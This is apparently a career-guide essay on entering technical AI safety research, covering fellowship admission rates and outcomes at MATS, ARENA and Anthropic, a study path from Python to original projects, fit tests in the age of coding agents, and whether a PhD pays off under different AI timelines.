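The MATS fellowship that starts in January 2027 lasts 12 weeks and pays $19,200, with free housing and food. Anthropic's fellowship pays $3,850 a week for four months, or a little more than $65,000, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. ARENA teaches a course instead of placing people with a research mentor. It houses participants in London for up to five weeks, and its alumni often go on to fellowships such as MATS.

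Competition has grown quickly. MATS received 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, in summer 2026, according to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, an unsigned MATS analysis of its own data. ARENA had about 370 applications for 30 places on the course that began in January 2026. For the next course, it had 571 applications and made 30 or 35 offers (its report gives both figures), so the admission rate fell from about 8% to 5% or 6%.

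MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where people dropped out in summer 2026, after the removal of duplicate applications:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or team | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

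Most rejected applicants lose little time. The first application takes a few hours, and only people who get further face a coding assessment of three to five hours and any tests that mentors set. Applicants who reached the mentors had about a 16% chance of an offer.

If each application has a 6% chance of success and the results are independent, someone who applies to five programmes has a 27% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.94⁵), and someone who applies to ten has a 46% chance. The true figures are lower for a weak applicant, because programmes tend to reject the same application for the same reasons. Still, ten rejections in a row are weak evidence about ability, since more than half of applicants with these odds would get them. MATS encourages people to reapply and says it routinely admits people who have applied many times.

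Applicants also need to plan early. MATS closed applications for its January 2027 programme on 6 September 2026. Someone who took ARENA's course, then a 12-week MATS fellowship, then a full-year extension would spend about 16 months in training, not counting the gaps between them.

### How far selection explains the results

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. The programme accepts about one in 17 applicants, who already want to do this work, and many of those it accepts would have found a job in the field anyway, so the 75% figure doesn't measure its effect.

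When ARENA's May course ended, six of its 26 participants had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all six had secured them before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of them as a direct result of the course. At the end of the January course, four of 29 participants were in hiring processes and 24 were applying or planning to. No job could be credited to either course by its last day, though the courses may have helped participants later.

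The fellowship at a company offers a more direct route to a job. Anthropic said in early 2026 that over 40% of earlier fellows had received a full-time offer, while Built In later gave a range of 25% to 50%. The company is choosing from people it has watched for four months, so the fellowship is partly a long interview. It is no less useful to someone who gets in, but the offer rate is weak evidence of how much fellows learn.

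MATS's data also suggest that selection is far from precise. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, information from applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings in three successive cohorts. Much of the rest may depend on the project and on how well the fellow and mentor get on. Some rejected applicants would probably have done as well as some fellows.

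A better test would compare MATS fellows with the 63 people MATS put on its waiting list in summer 2026. Suppose that after two years 75% of the fellows worked in the field, and so did 60% of those on the waiting list who never got a place. The fellowship could then have raised the share working in the field by about 15 percentage points at most, since the fellows were also somewhat stronger applicants.

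MATS surveyed 123 alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them. Better research or technical skills got 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. People who had done well were more likely to answer, so this isn't a fair sample, but it suggests that fellowships work at least partly by making good people visible to employers. With supervisors so scarce, that visibility helps the fellow a lot, but it does less good for the world if the job would otherwise have gone to someone just as good.

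An extension to the MATS fellowship may matter more than the first 12 weeks, because some employers told MATS Research that three-month projects are often too short to show whether someone can work independently. MATS has advertised that over 80% of fellows receive a further 6 to 12 months, at $7,680 a month, but its *Autumn 2026* reports that roughly 80% of those who applied for an extension got one.

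### What to learn, in order

The basics are the same for most empirical work, whichever route a person takes:

1. Python. A beginner can work through a free course such as *Automate the Boring Stuff with Python*, then build something useful. A good target is a program that reads a file of model answers and counts the refusals.
2. Linear algebra, with a little calculus. A network layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights. With inputs (2, 1) and rows of weights (3, −1) and (0, 4), the results are 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5 and 0 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 4. Calculus shows how changing a weight changes the loss.
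3. Probability. If one model fails 14 of 100 tests and another fails 9 of 100, a learner should be able to work out that chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a quarter of the time.
4. Deep learning. The usual first exercise is to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, using the software library PyTorch. A small language model is a sensible next step.
5. Reproducing a paper. It is best to choose one key result that needs only a small, open model, and to write down the expected numbers before running anything. 80,000 Hours suggests getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours.
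6. A small original project. The easiest kind changes one thing about the reproduced experiment. Someone who has rebuilt a probe for false statements in English could test whether it works in Spanish.

80,000 Hours says programming and practical machine learning matter much more than the mathematics, which people learn by solving problems. For theory, though, it suggests spending 10 to 100 hours reading about one topic and then a similar amount of time trying to come up with new ideas about it.

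Participants in ARENA's May course guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken them 9.6 weeks instead of five. One said the main benefit was the structure and motivation to do it at all. A disciplined person who can't get a place could therefore work through the same curriculum in two or three months, but they would miss the lunches and dinners where participants said they learned most about the field.

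The sixth step is a better point to let an agent write the code than the first five, because a learner who has never debugged a network will find it hard to tell when an agent's network has a bug. During the first five steps, an agent can still explain an error or set exercises.

### Testing fit now that agents write code

The tests of personal fit that 80,000 Hours collected, such as reproducing a typical paper in a few hundred hours, predate coding agents. Someone using an agent might now pass them quickly but understand very little of the result.

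Coding tests may have been a poor guide even earlier. According to MATS (2026), scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into three cohorts, but not how mentors later rated the people admitted. MATS could only check the people it admitted, though, so the test may still have helped screen out applicants who would have done poorly.

Programmes are trying other tests. MATS now assesses research taste as well as technical skill for its empirical track, and one mentor, Neel Nanda, asks applicants to do about 12 hours of original research. Cheating is a problem for any such test. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* lists "Cheated" as a possible result, for applicants who misused AI tools.

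A reader could replace the old tests with three exercises that allow agents but depend on judgement:

- Have an agent reproduce a paper, then find the weakest part of its work and explain, without the agent's help, what would fix it.
- Ask a friend to plant an error in a working experiment that makes the result look better, and see how long it takes to find.
- Spend 12 hours on a small open question about a model anyone can download. Predict each result beforehand, write two pages, and ask a researcher which conclusions they believe.

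These exercises have no track record, and failing one once proves little. Someone who dislikes all three after some practice would probably dislike the job.

### For and against a PhD

A PhD gives a student years of practice at choosing questions, the skill current AI agents seem worst at. Most research leads have a PhD, and professors need one. 80,000 Hours adds that a student with a good mentor and topic may do as much good as they would in an early-career job.

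Much about a PhD depends on the supervisor, whose quality is hard to judge in advance, so 80,000 Hours advises asking current and former students frank questions. Many people find the work isolating, with long periods of little feedback. Rogers-Smith thought universities were generally poor places to learn machine learning engineering. His guide mentions ten people who were leading research without a PhD in April 2022, but says several of them might have done better work five years later with a PhD.

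Getting in takes time too. Applicants to a top-20 programme roughly need one first-author workshop paper and one major conference paper on which they are about third author. Many spend a year or two as research assistants to meet this standard. Someone who started as an assistant in 2027 might not begin the degree until 2029, and would finish in 2034. European degrees are often a year or two shorter than American ones, but may require a master's degree first.

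The case for a PhD is strongest when a student has a specific offer from a good supervisor to work on a topic they would choose anyway. It is weak for someone who mainly wants to run experiments, or who wants the degree because it feels like the next step.

### How the reader's forecast changes the choice

A five-year degree begun in autumn 2027 ends in 2032. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about six months into the degree. By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the median expert on its panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, assuming it arrives this century. That would leave 18 years of work between graduation and AGI.

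These dates concern different events. OpenAI's is the company's target for automating one kind of work. The panel's definition of AGI requires AI to outperform about nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, so AI research could be automated long before AGI arrives. This decision depends on when another human researcher would stop adding much, which neither date directly shows.

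A simple model shows what follows from different answers. Suppose one person spends a year preparing and starts work in autumn 2028, doing one unit of useful research a year. Another starts a PhD in autumn 2027, does half a unit a year for five years, and then does more each year than the first person. The totals depend on when human research stops adding much:

| Human research stops adding much in autumn | Job from 2028 | PhD that doubles later output | PhD that adds a fifth to later output |
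|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2035 | 7 | 8.5 | 6.1 |
| 2050 | 22 | 38.5 | 24.1 |

The PhD comes out ahead for any date after about 2033 if it doubles later output, but only after about 2039 if it raises later output by a fifth. How much the degree would raise this person's output therefore matters about as much as the forecast, which partly supports 80,000 Hours' view that fit should count for more than timing.

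Readers are usually unsure of the date. Someone who gives equal odds to 2030 and 2050 should expect 12 units from the job, 20 from the better PhD and 12.8 from the worse one. The 2050 case contributes most to these averages because it allows more years of work. But a year of research may be worth more if powerful AI is close and few people are ready to work on it. If a unit in the 2030 case is worth more than about four times as much as a unit in the 2050 case, the job beats the worse PhD.

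A reader who is confident that research will be automated by 2030 should look for a job or fellowship now, while one who expects decades of human research should take a good PhD offer seriously. For a reader whose view falls in between, it makes sense to apply for all three and compare the offers. A PhD is less risky than the table suggests because a student can leave if the outlook changes, but many others might then be looking for the same jobs.

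### Location and fallback careers

Most of the work is in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, with smaller groups in cities such as Oxford, New York, Pittsburgh and Boston. MATS and Anthropic run their fellowships from Berkeley and London. Anthropic's allows remote work, while MATS considers it only for exceptional candidates. MATS covers travel and helps with US visas, but a 12-week move is still difficult for someone with children or an employer who won't hold their job. Gray Swan's engineering job was open to remote workers, so a person who can't move may find it easier to get a job than a fellowship.

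80,000 Hours considers the fallback options good because the same skills lead to well-paid jobs in software and machine learning, and technical experience is valuable in AI governance. Software jobs may now be a less reliable fallback, because if agents take over the junior work in safety research, they will also take over much of the junior work at ordinary software companies. Fallbacks that combine machine learning with another field, such as security, medicine, statistics or regulation, look safer. People who can accept the risk of speeding up AI could also work on ordinary AI products.

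### Three readers

A software engineer with six years' experience who lives with their family in a city with no AI companies would do well to keep their job at first, spend about 100 hours over three months reproducing one result with an agent's help, and apply for remote research engineering jobs at the same time. ARENA is also worth trying, although only four people in its May group had more than a year's experience as professional software engineers, compared with seven in January. It would make sense to stop after nine months and ten applications without getting past a technical interview, but not because of rejections alone. After that, a security or infrastructure job at a safety organisation would make better use of what they already know.

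A mathematics student in the third year of a four-year degree has more time and less idea of what the work is like. They could spend 20 hours reading about one theoretical problem and 20 trying to make progress on it, then 40 on a small experiment, and see which they keep thinking about afterwards. If either goes well, the next step is a summer project with a supervisor who has time to give feedback. In the final year, they can apply for PhDs and fellowships at the same time. If they start a PhD, they should set a date about two years in to ask whether they would choose the same topic and supervisor again. If they would not, or if agents can already do most of the planned thesis, that is the time to leave, with a master's degree if the university offers one. They could still go into finance, statistics or software verification.

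The first step for a biologist, say a virologist on a research contract, is to ask a few teams that test models for biological risks what they have trouble judging, rather than to learn Python. The virologist could then spend two weeks writing a small set of questions about harmless laboratory work and checking that a model can't guess the answers from the wording. This requires only basic code, which an agent can help with, and it shows a team a skill most machine learning researchers lack. MATS's biosecurity track is an obvious place to apply. If every team wants a programmer rather than a virologist after six months, it is time to stop. Work on vaccines or pandemic preparedness also reduces the risk of a global catastrophe, and the virologist is already qualified to do it.
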